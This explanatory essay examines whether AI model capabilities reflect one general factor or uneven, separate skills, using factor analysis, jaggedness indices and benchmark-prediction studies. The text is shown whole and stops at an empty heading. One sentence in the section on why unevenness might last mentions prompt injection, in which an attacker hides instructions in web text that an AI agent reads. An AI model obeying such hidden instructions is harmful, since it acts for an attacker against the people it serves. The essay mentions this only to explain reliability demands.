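# How uneven AI capabilities are: one general factor or many independent skills

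## What a general factor and a jagged profile are

AI language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are very good at some tasks and poor at others. This unevenness matters for safety because some harmful outcomes would require several skills together. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* that catastrophic acts such as planning a biological attack rarely depend on one narrow skill, and need a combination of reasoning, coding and domain knowledge. If a model had all of the necessary skills but one, governments and companies would have until the last one arrived to prepare. That could take years, or it could happen so soon that the earlier skills would be almost the only warning.

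AI models that do better on one test mostly do better on the others too, as if a single ability lay behind all the scores. Yet the same models are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others, which at first seems hard to reconcile with a single ability.

### Scores that rise together

The first observation comes from a table in which each row is a model, each column is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks used to test AI models), and each cell holds a score. Krakauer (2026) built such a table in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, using 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Its 14 benchmarks cover general knowledge, mathematics, programming and science. Only 42% of the cells are filled, because researchers seldom test new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones.

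The correlation between two columns is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly models that score high in one tend to score high in the other. To compute it, we restate each score as how far it is above or below the column's average, in units of the column's standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). We then multiply each model's two restated scores and average the products over all models. The correlation is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, 0 when they show no straight-line trend, and −1 when they lie on a falling straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the models in each column. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks in its collection.

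When every pair of tests in a set correlates positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. The idea comes from research on people. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared boys at a preparatory school on classics, French, English, mathematics, music and the ability to tell two nearly identical tones apart. All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40 between music and telling tones apart to 0.83 between classics and French. Spearman concluded that dissimilar intellectual activities correlate because they all draw, in different degrees, on some "common fundamental Function". He also warned against reading too much into a single case, because a correlation describes only a tendency. The best musician in the school, for example, was far from standing high intellectually.

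When models that score well on one test tend to score well on the others (a positive manifold), one number per model can summarise much of the table. A general factor is a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of what many test scores have in common. Researchers extract it by factor analysis or by a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of their variance (how much the scores differ) as possible. A test's loading is how strongly the test is related to the factor, and the residual is the part of a score that the factor doesn't predict.

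By most estimates, the general factor accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in people's test scores. Krakauer and the paper *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* both give that range. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the share at 40 to 50% and the average correlation between two human ability tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. These figures are consistent, since if ten tests all correlated with one another at 0.5, the first principal component would capture 55% of their variance. The remaining variance in people's scores, about half, comes from narrower abilities, the peculiarities of single tests and measurement error. Psychologists still dispute whether the general factor causes the scores or only summarises them.

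### Uneven profiles

The second observation comes from reading across a row of the same table. A model's capability profile is its set of levels across a list of skills. Raw scores don't reliably show how even a profile is, because scoring 75% on a hard test takes more skill than scoring 75% on an easy one.

*General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) shows that an agent with even scores across tasks can be less general than one with uneven scores. It compares two imaginary agents that both average 0.625 on six tasks. The first gets a middling score on every task, but it neglects an entire subject at every level of difficulty. The second does very well on some tasks and fails two completely, which makes it look like the specialist, but its failures are all on harder problems and it is consistently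 good at the easy ones. The paper therefore defines generality as solving the whole range of tasks up to a given difficulty, which requires a way to measure difficulty.

Most discussion of AI instead uses people as the yardstick. Jaggedness is the unevenness of a capability profile, usually measured against human levels on the same skills. The roboticist Hans Moravec described such unevenness in 1988, when he remarked that high-level reasoning took computers relatively little computation and low-level perception took a great deal. Morris and colleagues trace the term to a 2023 study of knowledge workers by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who found that how hard a task seems to people does not predict whether AI can do it.

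Morris and colleagues call jaggedness "inherently anthropocentric". A model is jagged only to the extent that its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from that of the human population, so a model that matched the human pattern would count as smooth. A being with a different mix of abilities could consider the same model smooth.

Their proposed measure makes the yardstick explicit. For each skill, take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

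z = (x − μ) / σ

Any z-value beyond a set limit, such as 3 in either direction, counts as the limit, so that one vastly superhuman skill cannot outweigh all the others. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's z-values across skills. An index of 0 means that the profile is even, but the model can still be above or below human level, as long as the gap is the same for every skill.

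Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the worked example. It scored 13.2 points on a mathematics competition, where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so z = 1.99. It scored 41% on a test of visual reasoning, where the human average was 64.2% and the standard deviation 22.8 points, so z = −1.02. These two z-scores give an index of 1.50. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the z-scores are 2.29 and 0.47, and the index falls to 0.91 because visual reasoning improved more than mathematics.

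Two skills are far too few to characterise a model, and Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method. The profile also depends heavily on which humans the model is compared with. The mathematics baseline comes from students strong enough to enter a selective competition. If the baseline were ordinary adults, the model's mathematics score would be much further above average, and its profile would be more jagged even though the model had not changed.

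Models newer than those two still have jagged profiles. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. By then, AI systems had contributed formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The five best models on the exam answered 96 to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated runs and close variants of a question. Across the models, 73% of wrong answers concerned visual perception. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had already gotten wrong, so its scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in ordinary use and better evidence of which tasks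 they find difficult.

### Correlation across models and evenness within a model

Two questions are easy to confuse: whether models that are better at skill A are also better at skill B, and whether a single model is equally far along in both. The first can be answered by correlating scores across a group of models. The second requires comparing one model's profile against a yardstick from outside the group.

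An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose four models, each newer than the last, take three tests scored in points with no upper limit. The human averages are in the bottom row, and the human standard deviation is 20 points on every test.

| | Coding | Chemistry | Image reading | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20 | 30 | 5 | 0.74 |
| Model 2 | 40 | 45 | 10 | 1.01 |
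| Model 3 | 60 | 60 | 15 | 1.30 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 75 | 20 | 1.59 |
| Human average | 50 | 50 | 60 | |

Each new model gains 20 points in coding, 15 in chemistry and 5 in image reading. The correlation between each pair of skills is therefore 1, and one general factor accounts for 100% of the variance. Anyone who knows a model's coding score can work out the other two. Even so, the models' profiles are jagged, and the jaggedness more than doubles from the first model to the last. Model 4 is 1.5 standard deviations above the human average in coding and 2 below it in image reading, where no model scores more than a third of the human average.

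This is because calculating a correlation first restates each score relative to the average and spread of its column, which removes information about how high or low the column's scores are overall. Subtracting 1,000 points from every image-reading score would leave the correlations unchanged. The calculation also excludes the row of human scores.

Suppose some purpose requires all three skills at the human average. That average is then the threshold at which each skill becomes sufficient. Coding and chemistry both reach it with Model 3. Image reading, gaining 5 points per model, would reach it with Model 12. If developers released two models a year, image reading would get there four and a half years after the other two skills, even though one factor explains everything in this example.

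Conversely, test scores can be uncorrelated across models even when no model is noticeably jagged. For example, four other models might score either 49 or 51 in coding and either 49 or 51 in chemistry, with one model for each combination. The correlation between the two tests would be zero, but every model would be within a point of the human average on both.

People confuse the two questions partly because they are nearly the same for humans. Psychologists compute correlations across people and also measure each person's profile against other people. If all correlations between human tests were 1, each person would be equally far above or below average on every test, so every profile would be flat. For AI, the correlations are computed across models, but profiles are still measured against people, so a model's profile could be jagged even if all the correlations were 1.

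The word "general" also causes confusion. Ilić and Gignac note that many computer scientists use "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level ability, whereas psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the pattern of positive correlations, which appears at all levels of ability. In the psychologists' sense, a group of models that are all weak could have a very strong general factor. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues add that the factor is a property of the sample of test-takers and does not measure how general any one of them is.

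### Three positions

Researchers hold three broad positions on how AI skills relate to one another. One is that a single factor explains most of the differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes benchmark data as dominated by one "General Capability" dimension, but leaves open whether that dimension reflects one deep ability or developers' work on many skills at once.

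Others hold that skills are largely separate, so progress in one brings little progress in the rest. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, policy researcher Helen Toner expects AI capabilities to stay extremely uneven. Her prediction fits with separate skills but does not require them, since the models in the invented table are also extremely uneven.

The remaining position is that skills share a trend but keep lasting gaps. A gap is the difference in level between two skills at one moment, each measured against its threshold or a human baseline. The main evidence for this position comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI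 Models* reports that time horizons grow at similar exponential rates in different domains but stand at different levels. METR expects time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks, which is as wide as the range from a minute of work to a week.

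## The case that one factor explains most differences between models

If one factor explains most of the differences between language models, a single number for each model should roughly predict how it compares with other models on almost any test, including tests it hasn't taken. Researchers have checked this on larger and larger tables of scores since 2023, and most of the results support it.

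### From a table of scores to a factor

Researchers first standardise the scores in each column so that every test has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A test with scores between 60 and 70 then counts as much as one with scores between 10 and 90, and the total variance in a table of K tests is K.

Researchers then correlate every pair of tests and look for the first principal component, the weighted sum of standardised scores that varies most across models. The squares of the weights must sum to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always give more variance. The second component is the weighted sum that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on, until the components together account for all of the variance.

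Suppose every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value r. No test then deserves more weight than another, so each weight is 1/√K. The variance of the weighted sum is 1/K times the sum of all entries in the table of correlations, which has K ones on its diagonal and r in the other K(K − 1) cells. That comes to 1 + (K − 1)r. Dividing by the total variance K gives the first component's share:

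share = (1 + (K − 1)r) / K

If 15 tests all correlate at 0.73, the first component explains (1 + 14 × 0.73) / 15, or about 75%, of the variance. Each of the other 14 components explains less than 2%. With more tests, the first component's share falls towards 0.73 but never below it. If the correlations differ from pair to pair, putting their average into the formula gives a minimum for the share, because the first component uses the best weights, which explain at least as much variance as equal weights.

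A component that explains 75% of the variance still leaves room for sizeable differences on single tests. In this example, 25% of the variance in each test is unexplained, so the residual's standard deviation is half the test's. If scores on a test have a standard deviation of 20 points, predictions from the component alone would typically miss by about 10.

Factor analysis is a close relative of this method. It treats each standardised score as a sum of two parts:

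score = loading × factor + specific part

The specific part covers what is peculiar to one test, including measurement error, and the method assumes that the specific parts of different tests are uncorrelated. Principal component analysis has no separate term for this, so its first component includes some of the variance peculiar to single tests. In the example with equal correlations, one factor explains exactly r of the variance, which is 73%, while the component explains 75%. The difference is larger with few tests and weak correlations. For four tests correlated at 0.5, the component explains 62.5% and the factor explains 50%.

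Analysts also have several rules for deciding how many factors to keep, and the rules can disagree about the same table. Under Kaiser's rule, they keep every component with a variance above 1, which is the amount a single test contributes. In parallel analysis, they keep components larger than those found in random data of the same size. They can also keep enough factors to explain a chosen share of the variance, or balance the fit against the number of factors.

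After choosing how many factors to keep, analysts usually rotate them to make them easier to interpret. This is like turning the axes on a map, which changes the coordinates of every point but not the distances between them. The same scores can therefore appear as one large factor with some small contrasts, or as several medium-sized factors. Ilić (2023), in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, points out that common rotations that keep the factors uncorrelated make it mathematically impossible to extract a general factor. A study may therefore report several factors even when its data contain a strong general one.

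### The first studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models from the GPT-3 era on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, an early study that found several factors. They kept three, which they interpreted as comprehension (33% of the variance), language modelling (predicting the next word in a text; 31%) and reasoning (17%). Together the three explained 82%, and Burnell and colleagues concluded that the capabilities of language models are "not monolithic".

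However, the average correlation between the study's tasks was 0.56, so by the formula above, a single component would have accounted for at least 58% of the variance. The three factors also correlated with one another, at 0.51 for comprehension and reasoning, 0.43 for comprehension and language modelling, and 0.22 for language modelling and reasoning, though the last estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero. Larger models scored higher on all three factors. The study is therefore compatible with a general factor that has narrower abilities beneath it, which is how most psychologists describe human abilities.

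One of its results does count against a single factor. Models trained to follow instructions did better on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse on language modelling (−0.50). The sample of 29 models is small for an analysis of 27 tasks, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual statistics. A second analysis using Bayesian methods, which work better with small samples, sorted the tasks into similar groups.

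Ilić's preprint reported that one factor explained 85% of the variance among 1,232 models on a public leaderboard, and later papers still quote that number. The published study by Ilić and Gignac replaced it with 66%, based on 591 models and 12 tests of mathematics, knowledge, reading and reasoning. The correlations between tests were all positive and averaged 0.73. Ilić and Gignac had expected four narrower factors below the general one, but found only one narrower factor, which combined reading with domain knowledge.

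They also reported omega hierarchical, the share of variance in a model's total score, added up over all tests, that comes from the general factor. It was 0.94, compared with values in the middle to high 0.80s for human test batteries. This can be much higher than 66% because the peculiarities of single tests partly cancel in the total. In this sample, a model's total score therefore measured almost entirely the general factor, though each single test measured it much less purely.

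Measurement error explains part of the contrast with people. It lowers correlations, and tests for models have little of it because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The median test in the study had about 300 questions. Among the six shortest tests, with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was 0.63, still above the human range of 0.45 to 0.50. The tests also covered fewer abilities than a full human battery and included nothing on spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac say this may have inflated the general factor.

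*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. All eight benchmarks had positive weights on the first component. The second emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming.

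They then compared the components with training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training a model. Within a family of models that one developer built in the same way at different sizes, the first component rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute:

capability = θ × log(compute) + ν

Here θ and ν are constants for each family. The line accounted for more than 90% of the variation within each family, but the slopes differed a lot between families. Ten times more compute raised the first component by 0.52 for Meta's Llama 2 models and by 0.13 for Meta's older OPT models. On this account, families turn compute into much the same capability, but with different efficiency.

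This supports a general factor more strongly than the 80% alone, because compute was not among the scores. Ruan and colleagues also used the components of models weaker than GPT-3.5 to accurately predict GPT-4's performance on agent tests. But those predictions used more than the first component and relied heavily on programming ability.

### Current benchmarks on a common scale

All these models are far weaker than today's, and most of the benchmarks are obsolete, so the results are mainly of historical interest. Newer data show the same pattern on harder tests.

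Benchmarks on different topics correlate almost as strongly as benchmarks on the same topic. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks behind its median correlation of 0.73 into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. If mathematics and coding were separate skills, the gap should be much larger. The comparison covers only about 15 benchmarks, some pairs share as few as five models, and the wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

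Epoch AI uses this agreement between benchmarks to justify its Capabilities Index, which gives each model one number. The index also makes it possible to compare models from different years, which may have no informative test in common. Most benchmarks are informative for only a short time, since weak models score near zero on them and strong models soon score near 100%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, describe the method behind the index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. Leaving aside the points a model can get by guessing, the expected score is:

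score = σ(a × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability is far below a benchmark's difficulty scores close to zero, one whose capability matches it scores about 50%, and one far above it scores close to 100%. If some models took both an easy and a hard benchmark, their scores show how much harder the hard one is. That puts a model that took only the easy benchmark on the same scale as one that took only the hard benchmark. Ho and colleagues combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models this way.

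The index correlates with its own benchmarks at a median of 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. This is weak evidence for a general factor, because Epoch AI calculates the index from those benchmarks using a method that assumes one dimension. Ho and colleagues themselves call a single number over-simplified. The trend over time is more informative. According to the full paper on the Rosetta Stone method, estimated capability rises linearly over time, although the calculation uses neither release dates nor compute. Among the leading models, it rises by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

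Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) report an apparent counterexample in *From Benchmarks to Skills*. They scored 60 models on 44 tasks and extracted eight factors, with names such as long-document comprehension, specialised domain knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. Every factor reappeared almost unchanged when they removed 30% of the models at random. With six or seven factors, distinct skills merged or disappeared, and with nine or ten, the extra factors were redundant.

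Eight factors for 44 tasks still means that the tasks overlap a great deal. A model's results on 12 well-chosen tasks were enough to reconstruct its scores on all 44 with little error. The study is also weaker evidence against a general factor than the number eight suggests, because its method assumes that the underlying skills are uncorrelated. The method therefore divides anything that all tasks share among the eight factors, and could not have shown a general factor above them. The eight skills may still be real, but the study can't be used to determine how strongly they are correlated.

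Factors fitted to earlier models may not extrapolate well to newer ones. When Maimon and colleagues fitted their factors to 48 earlier models and used them to reconstruct the scores of newer ones, the average squared error rose from 0.10 for the earlier models to between 0.32 and 0.42 for the newer ones. They interpret this as movement within the same set of skills, but we would also see an error three to four times as large if newer models had begun to differ in ways that the old factors don't capture.

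### Predicting scores that the method has not seen

A high share of variance explained is fairly easy to obtain, because every added component raises it, even one that only fits noise. In a table of six models, five components always explain 100%, regardless of the number of tests or the scores. Hiding some of the scores and predicting them from the rest is a stricter check, because the predictions can fail. Components that fit noise make these predictions worse, so the error stops falling once the useful components are included.

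In the largest test of this kind, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) gathered published scores for 84 models from 13 developers on 133 benchmarks, in areas including coding, mathematics, knowledge, vision, long documents and software tool use. Only 23.3% of the model-benchmark pairs have a score. They merged near-duplicate versions of models and benchmarks beforehand, because predicting one version's scores from another's would be trivial.

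Zeng and Papailiopoulos's main finding is that the table has an effective rank of 2. In a rank-2 table, each model and each benchmark is described by two numbers. Each score is the product of their first numbers plus the product of their second numbers. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied the rank, the error on hidden scores was lowest at 2. They also analyzed smaller tables with no missing scores. For 42 models on four benchmarks, the first component explained 90% of the variance, and the first two explained 98%. For 11 models on seven benchmarks, the figures were 78% and 91%. In the smallest table, one component also explained 90%, but this is much weaker evidence because the table had only six models.

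Their prediction method, BenchPress, first transforms each percentage score s into log(s / (100 − s)). This stretches the scale near its ends, so that a rise from 95 to 98% counts as much as one from 50 to 72%. The method then standardises each benchmark and predicts the result of model m on benchmark b as a sum of four terms:

prediction = x̄ + (x̄ₘ − x̄) + (x̄_b − x̄) + (uₘ₁v_b₁ + uₘ₂v_b₂)

The first term is the global level, the average of all known scores. The second is the model offset, which is how far the model's average lies above or below the global level. The third is the benchmark offset, the same quantity for the benchmark. The last is the residual correction, which uses two numbers for the model and two for the benchmark. BenchPress fits these numbers to the known scores, with a penalty on large values to avoid fitting noise.

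In an invented example that uses plain points without the transformation, the average of all scores is 50, a model's average is 60, and the average on a hard benchmark is 30. The offsets are +10 for the model and −20 for the benchmark, so the prediction before correction is 50 + 10 − 20 = 40. If the model is relatively strong at coding and the benchmark tests coding, the correction might raise the prediction by 3 points to 43.

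Each model therefore has three numbers in the formula, one for its offset and two for its correction. The offset is the simplest kind of general factor because it raises or lowers the model's standardised result by the same amount on every benchmark.

To measure the error, Zeng and Papailiopoulos repeatedly hid part of each model's known scores and predicted them from the remaining ones. The median error was 4.6 points. Using only each benchmark's average gave an error of about 10. They compared many methods, and four of them, all with the same transformation of scores, show how much of the improvement one dimension can deliver:

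| Method | Numbers per model | Median error, as % of the true score |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark average only | 0 | 15.6 |
| Model's average standardised score | 1 | 11.8 |
| One factor with a loading for each benchmark | 1 | 10.1 |
| BenchPress | 3 | 7.8 |

One factor achieves about 70% of the improvement that BenchPress makes over the benchmark average. The comparison is rough because the methods differ in more than their number of factors, but it suggests that a general factor explains most of the differences between models and that the remaining differences are partly predictable.

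Some of the remaining error comes from noise in the scores rather than differences in skill. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that a model's score on the same benchmark can shift by more than 5 points depending on the software used to run the test, and by 1 to 3 points between repeated runs. Their table mixes scores from many set-ups, so a median error of 4.6 points may be close to the lowest that any method could achieve on this data.

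In another check, they predicted the scores on each of 43 benchmarks again after removing all other benchmarks in the same category. They had to predict mathematics results, for example, without any other mathematics tests. The error did not detectably change, though it should have risen sharply if each subject were its own skill. It did rise when they removed the benchmarks that correlated most strongly with the target, whatever their topic.

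### New models

Hiding scores at random is still a fairly easy test, since the method can learn from models released at the same time as the target or later. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore repeated the test for 27 models released in 2025, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1. For each one, they used only models released earlier, revealed a few of the new model's scores, and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.2 points with one revealed score, 4.8 with five, and 2.6 with ten.

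These numbers understate the error, because the calculation counts each revealed score as a prediction with zero error. The median model in the test had 34 known scores, so with ten revealed, nearly a third of its "predictions" were automatically correct. With ten revealed, the error was 0.5 points for Grok 3 Beta, which had only 21 known scores, and 5.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 79. The errors for models with many scores are a better guide, and they suggest that five to ten results can predict a new model's score on a typical benchmark to within about 4 to 7 points.

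In a stricter version, they set aside the newest 17 models together, so that no recent model could help predict another. Two factors still gave the lowest error on the transformed scale. On the original percentage scale, one, two and three factors did about equally well. This is the closest the study comes to supporting a single factor.

The results also hold beyond the original table. An August 2026 update with 129 models and 253 benchmarks gave a median error of 4.4 points. On each of two collections of scores that other groups assembled, BenchPress had an error of 2.9 points. Predicting each benchmark's median gave errors of 4.1 points on the first collection and 7.0 on the second. BenchPress was clearly better on both, though the gain on the first was small.

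Large errors can be common even when the median error is low. The prediction intervals had to be about 27 points wide to contain the true score 90% of the time. Some models are much harder to predict than others, especially those with a profile that no other model in the table shares. Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not test benchmarks for speech, robotics or scientific simulators.

### What the two factors mean

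To interpret the two dimensions, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the table with rank-2 predictions and extracted its components. The first is general capability. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, among the strongest models in the table, score highest on this component, and small or old models score lowest. All 133 benchmarks have weights of the same sign. Equal weights would each be 0.087, and the actual weights range from 0.042 to 0.097, so no single test or subject dominates.

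Filling in a table with a rank-2 method is bound to make it look orderly, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos also correlated models' positions on the first component with only the published scores on each benchmark. The correlation was positive for 131 of the 133 benchmarks, which is nearly a positive manifold across a far wider range of tests than the 12 that Ilić and Gignac used.

The second component separates benchmarks for coding and long documents from those for competition mathematics and searching the web as an agent. A model's position on it indicates what the model is relatively good at, given its overall level, rather than how strong it is. For example, the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are higher on it than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's component analysis has a similar second dimension, called "Claudiness" in its title, which varies with the developer.

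The one-factor position is that one factor explains most of the differences between models, so it is compatible with a second component that accounts for perhaps a tenth of the variance. But the variance outside the first factor is not all noise, because the second component improves predictions of scores that were not used to fit it.

### The benchmark offset

These predictions depend on information that the factors do not contain. To predict one model's score on a benchmark, BenchPress needs the benchmark offset, which reflects how well models in general do on that benchmark. The method removes the offset at the start, when it standardises each column of the table to an average of zero, and adds it back at the end, when it converts its predictions back into points. The same is true of every factor and component analysis described here.

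Unevenness that all models share can therefore be part of the offset, where no factor would show it. A one-factor formula fitted to the four invented models from earlier would recover any hidden image-reading score exactly, but only by starting from their low average on that test. The factor would not show how far below people they scored.

The difficulty D in the Capabilities Index likewise measures how hard a benchmark is for models, so D can be high for a test that most people find easy and low for one that only experts can pass.

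This also limits how well a general factor can predict a skill that nobody has measured yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models. On 23 benchmarks, they also varied how many models' scores BenchPress could use from the benchmark it was predicting. With scores from five models, an interval that contained the true result 80% of the time was 32 points wide, and with 20 models it was 23 points wide. For a benchmark with no scores, the method has no offset to start from. A model's general capability would then suggest how it ranks against other models, but not whether any of them can do the task.

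## The case that AI skills are largely separate

People who see AI skills as largely separate care more about what each model can do than about how models rank. They think a model's success at one kind of work is weak evidence that it can do another. They argue mostly from examples and from how developers train models, and seldom from tables of scores. They generally accept that AI is improving at most things, but expect some abilities to arrive long before others, in an order that will often surprise people.

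### The consulting experiment

The term "jaggedness" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, an experiment with management consultants by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. Its "frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it doesn't. The study appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in a journal in March 2026.

The participants were 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. After measuring the consultants' performance on a first task, the researchers randomly assigned them to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One kind of assignment was to develop and launch a new product, which involved generating ideas, analysing them and writing persuasively. The other was a brand strategy case that required combining figures from a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes.

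*Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, reports that consultants who used GPT-4 on the product assignment completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on the first task improved by 31%, and those in the upper half by 11%.

On the brand strategy case, GPT-4 made the results worse. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the correct answer, compared with 70.6% of those given GPT-4 and 60% of those given both GPT-4 and the introduction to prompting. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed the decisive information in the interviews, and consultants tended to trust its analysis.

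The experiment measured people using a model, so the fall in accuracy reflects both GPT-4's error and the consultants' readiness to accept it. The experiment also included only one case outside the frontier. The results therefore show that AI could help with one realistic task and do harm on another, but they don't show how common the second kind of task was.

GPT-4 is long obsolete, and later models can combine numbers and text on a much larger scale. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who worked on the experiment, gives an example from 2025 in *The Shape of AI*, a post in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. Researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which combine many medical studies to find out what the evidence supports. The model screened more than 146,000 citations, read full papers, extracted data and ran statistical analyses. It was more accurate than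 human reviewers and did in two days what would traditionally have been about 12 years of work.

### Why unevenness might last

Toner bases her prediction on differences between tasks, which she thinks will outlast any single model. Her examples of unevenness are already dated. Leading models of 2024 answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly, but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In 2025, a Claude model that ran a small shop in Anthropic's office could choose stock, set prices and chat with customers, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and passed up $100 for drinks that cost $15.

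One difference is how easily a computer can check the result. Developers now train models by reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the behaviour that led to correct answers more likely. This works well for mathematics and code, where a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run tests. It's much harder to apply to business strategy, where nobody may know for years whether a decision was good. Toner's other example is planning children's summer holidays around camps, friends and reviews, which is not intellectually demanding but has no obvious reward signal.

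Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, gives a similar explanation. He describes this kind of training as the major new stage in building language models in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). In another passage, reproduced in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (Weichart, 2026), he compares training with evolution. Human brains evolved under pressure to keep a tribe alive in the jungle, while training pushes language models to imitate human text, earn rewards on mathematics puzzles and win votes from users. Karpathy therefore expects the models' pattern of abilities to be very different from a human one, with spikes near the domains where programs can check answers.

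The further the benefits of this training spread beyond those domains, the less separate the skills are. Karpathy also observes that models trained this way learn to break problems into intermediate steps, which could help with many tasks that no program can check. Neither he nor Toner measures how much it helps. Correlations between benchmarks are a poor test of this, because a benchmark also needs answers that someone can check. Business strategy and summer planning are hard to include in a benchmark for much the same reason that they are hard to train on.

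Tasks also differ in how much of the necessary information a developer or user can give to a model. A programmer can paste code directly into a model's context window, the text it can process at once. Toner contrasts this with a colleague who manages grants at her university. The colleague has to use several awkward web portals, recognise which guidance is out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to call or email them. Much of this is not written down, and a system built to handle it at one university might not work at another. In the ChinaTalk interview *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she says most jobs have this kind of messy context. This reason concerns a model's access to information more than its ability, since a very capable new employee would also struggle without the information.

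Uses of AI also differ in whether somebody is trying to make the model fail. A scientist who uses AI for research has no opponent. A company whose AI agent reads web pages has to guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text. Military users have adversaries with strong reasons to find such weaknesses. A model that is reliable enough for a laboratory could therefore be too unreliable for military use.

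Finally, Toner argues that the boundary between physical and mental work is less clear than it looks. Robots can already mix and test certain kinds of new materials, but other experiments depend on tinkering, such as building a part, finding out why it doesn't fit and building another. An experienced scientist could advise on such an experiment by video call, so the advice would be a "cognitive" task by a common definition. But that advice draws on decades of handling equipment, and Toner doubts that a model without this experience would do well. On this account, training data are uneven because people have written down far more about some skills than others.

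Mollick adds memory to the list, because language models do not learn permanently from new tasks the way a human employee would. Many companies are working on this, but he thinks it may be harder than they expect. Without lasting memory, a model could be far better than people at analysis and still be unable to do many ordinary jobs.

These arguments can all hold even if skills are correlated across models. Toner is mainly interested in the order in which abilities arrive and the time between them. She accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and that it could be very disruptive before then. In the ChinaTalk interview, she is not certain that jaggedness will persist, and she considers fast and uniform progress possible but less likely.

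### Bottlenecks

Small gaps in ability can have large effects when every part of a job has to be done. In the Cochrane reviews, for example, GPT-4.1 could not open supplementary files or email authors to ask for unpublished data, which human reviewers routinely do. These problems accounted for less than 1% of the errors, but they meant that an expert still had to handle the exceptions. Mollick calls such weak points bottlenecks.

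Some bottlenecks have nothing to do with AI's abilities. AI might find promising drugs ten times faster, but clinical trials would still need to recruit patients and monitor them over time, and regulators would still need to review the results. Such delays make AI's effects uneven even if its skills are not. They support the prediction that whole jobs will change slowly, but they aren't evidence that AI's skills are separate.

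Mollick also discusses an objection from the writer Tomas Pueyo, who argues that human ability is more or less fixed while AI ability is growing quickly. Even AI's weakest skills could therefore overtake people's, and the remaining unevenness would make little practical difference. Mollick replies that AI is so uneven that its abilities may never fully cover the range of human tasks. The disagreement is partly about how fast the weakest skills are improving, since Pueyo's argument works if they are improving slowly but not if they are hardly improving at all. Mollick says in a later interview, Sana Labs' *Ethan Mollick*, that jaggedness shows where people are still needed, while the expansion of the frontier determines how useful AI is.

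### Weaknesses that have disappeared

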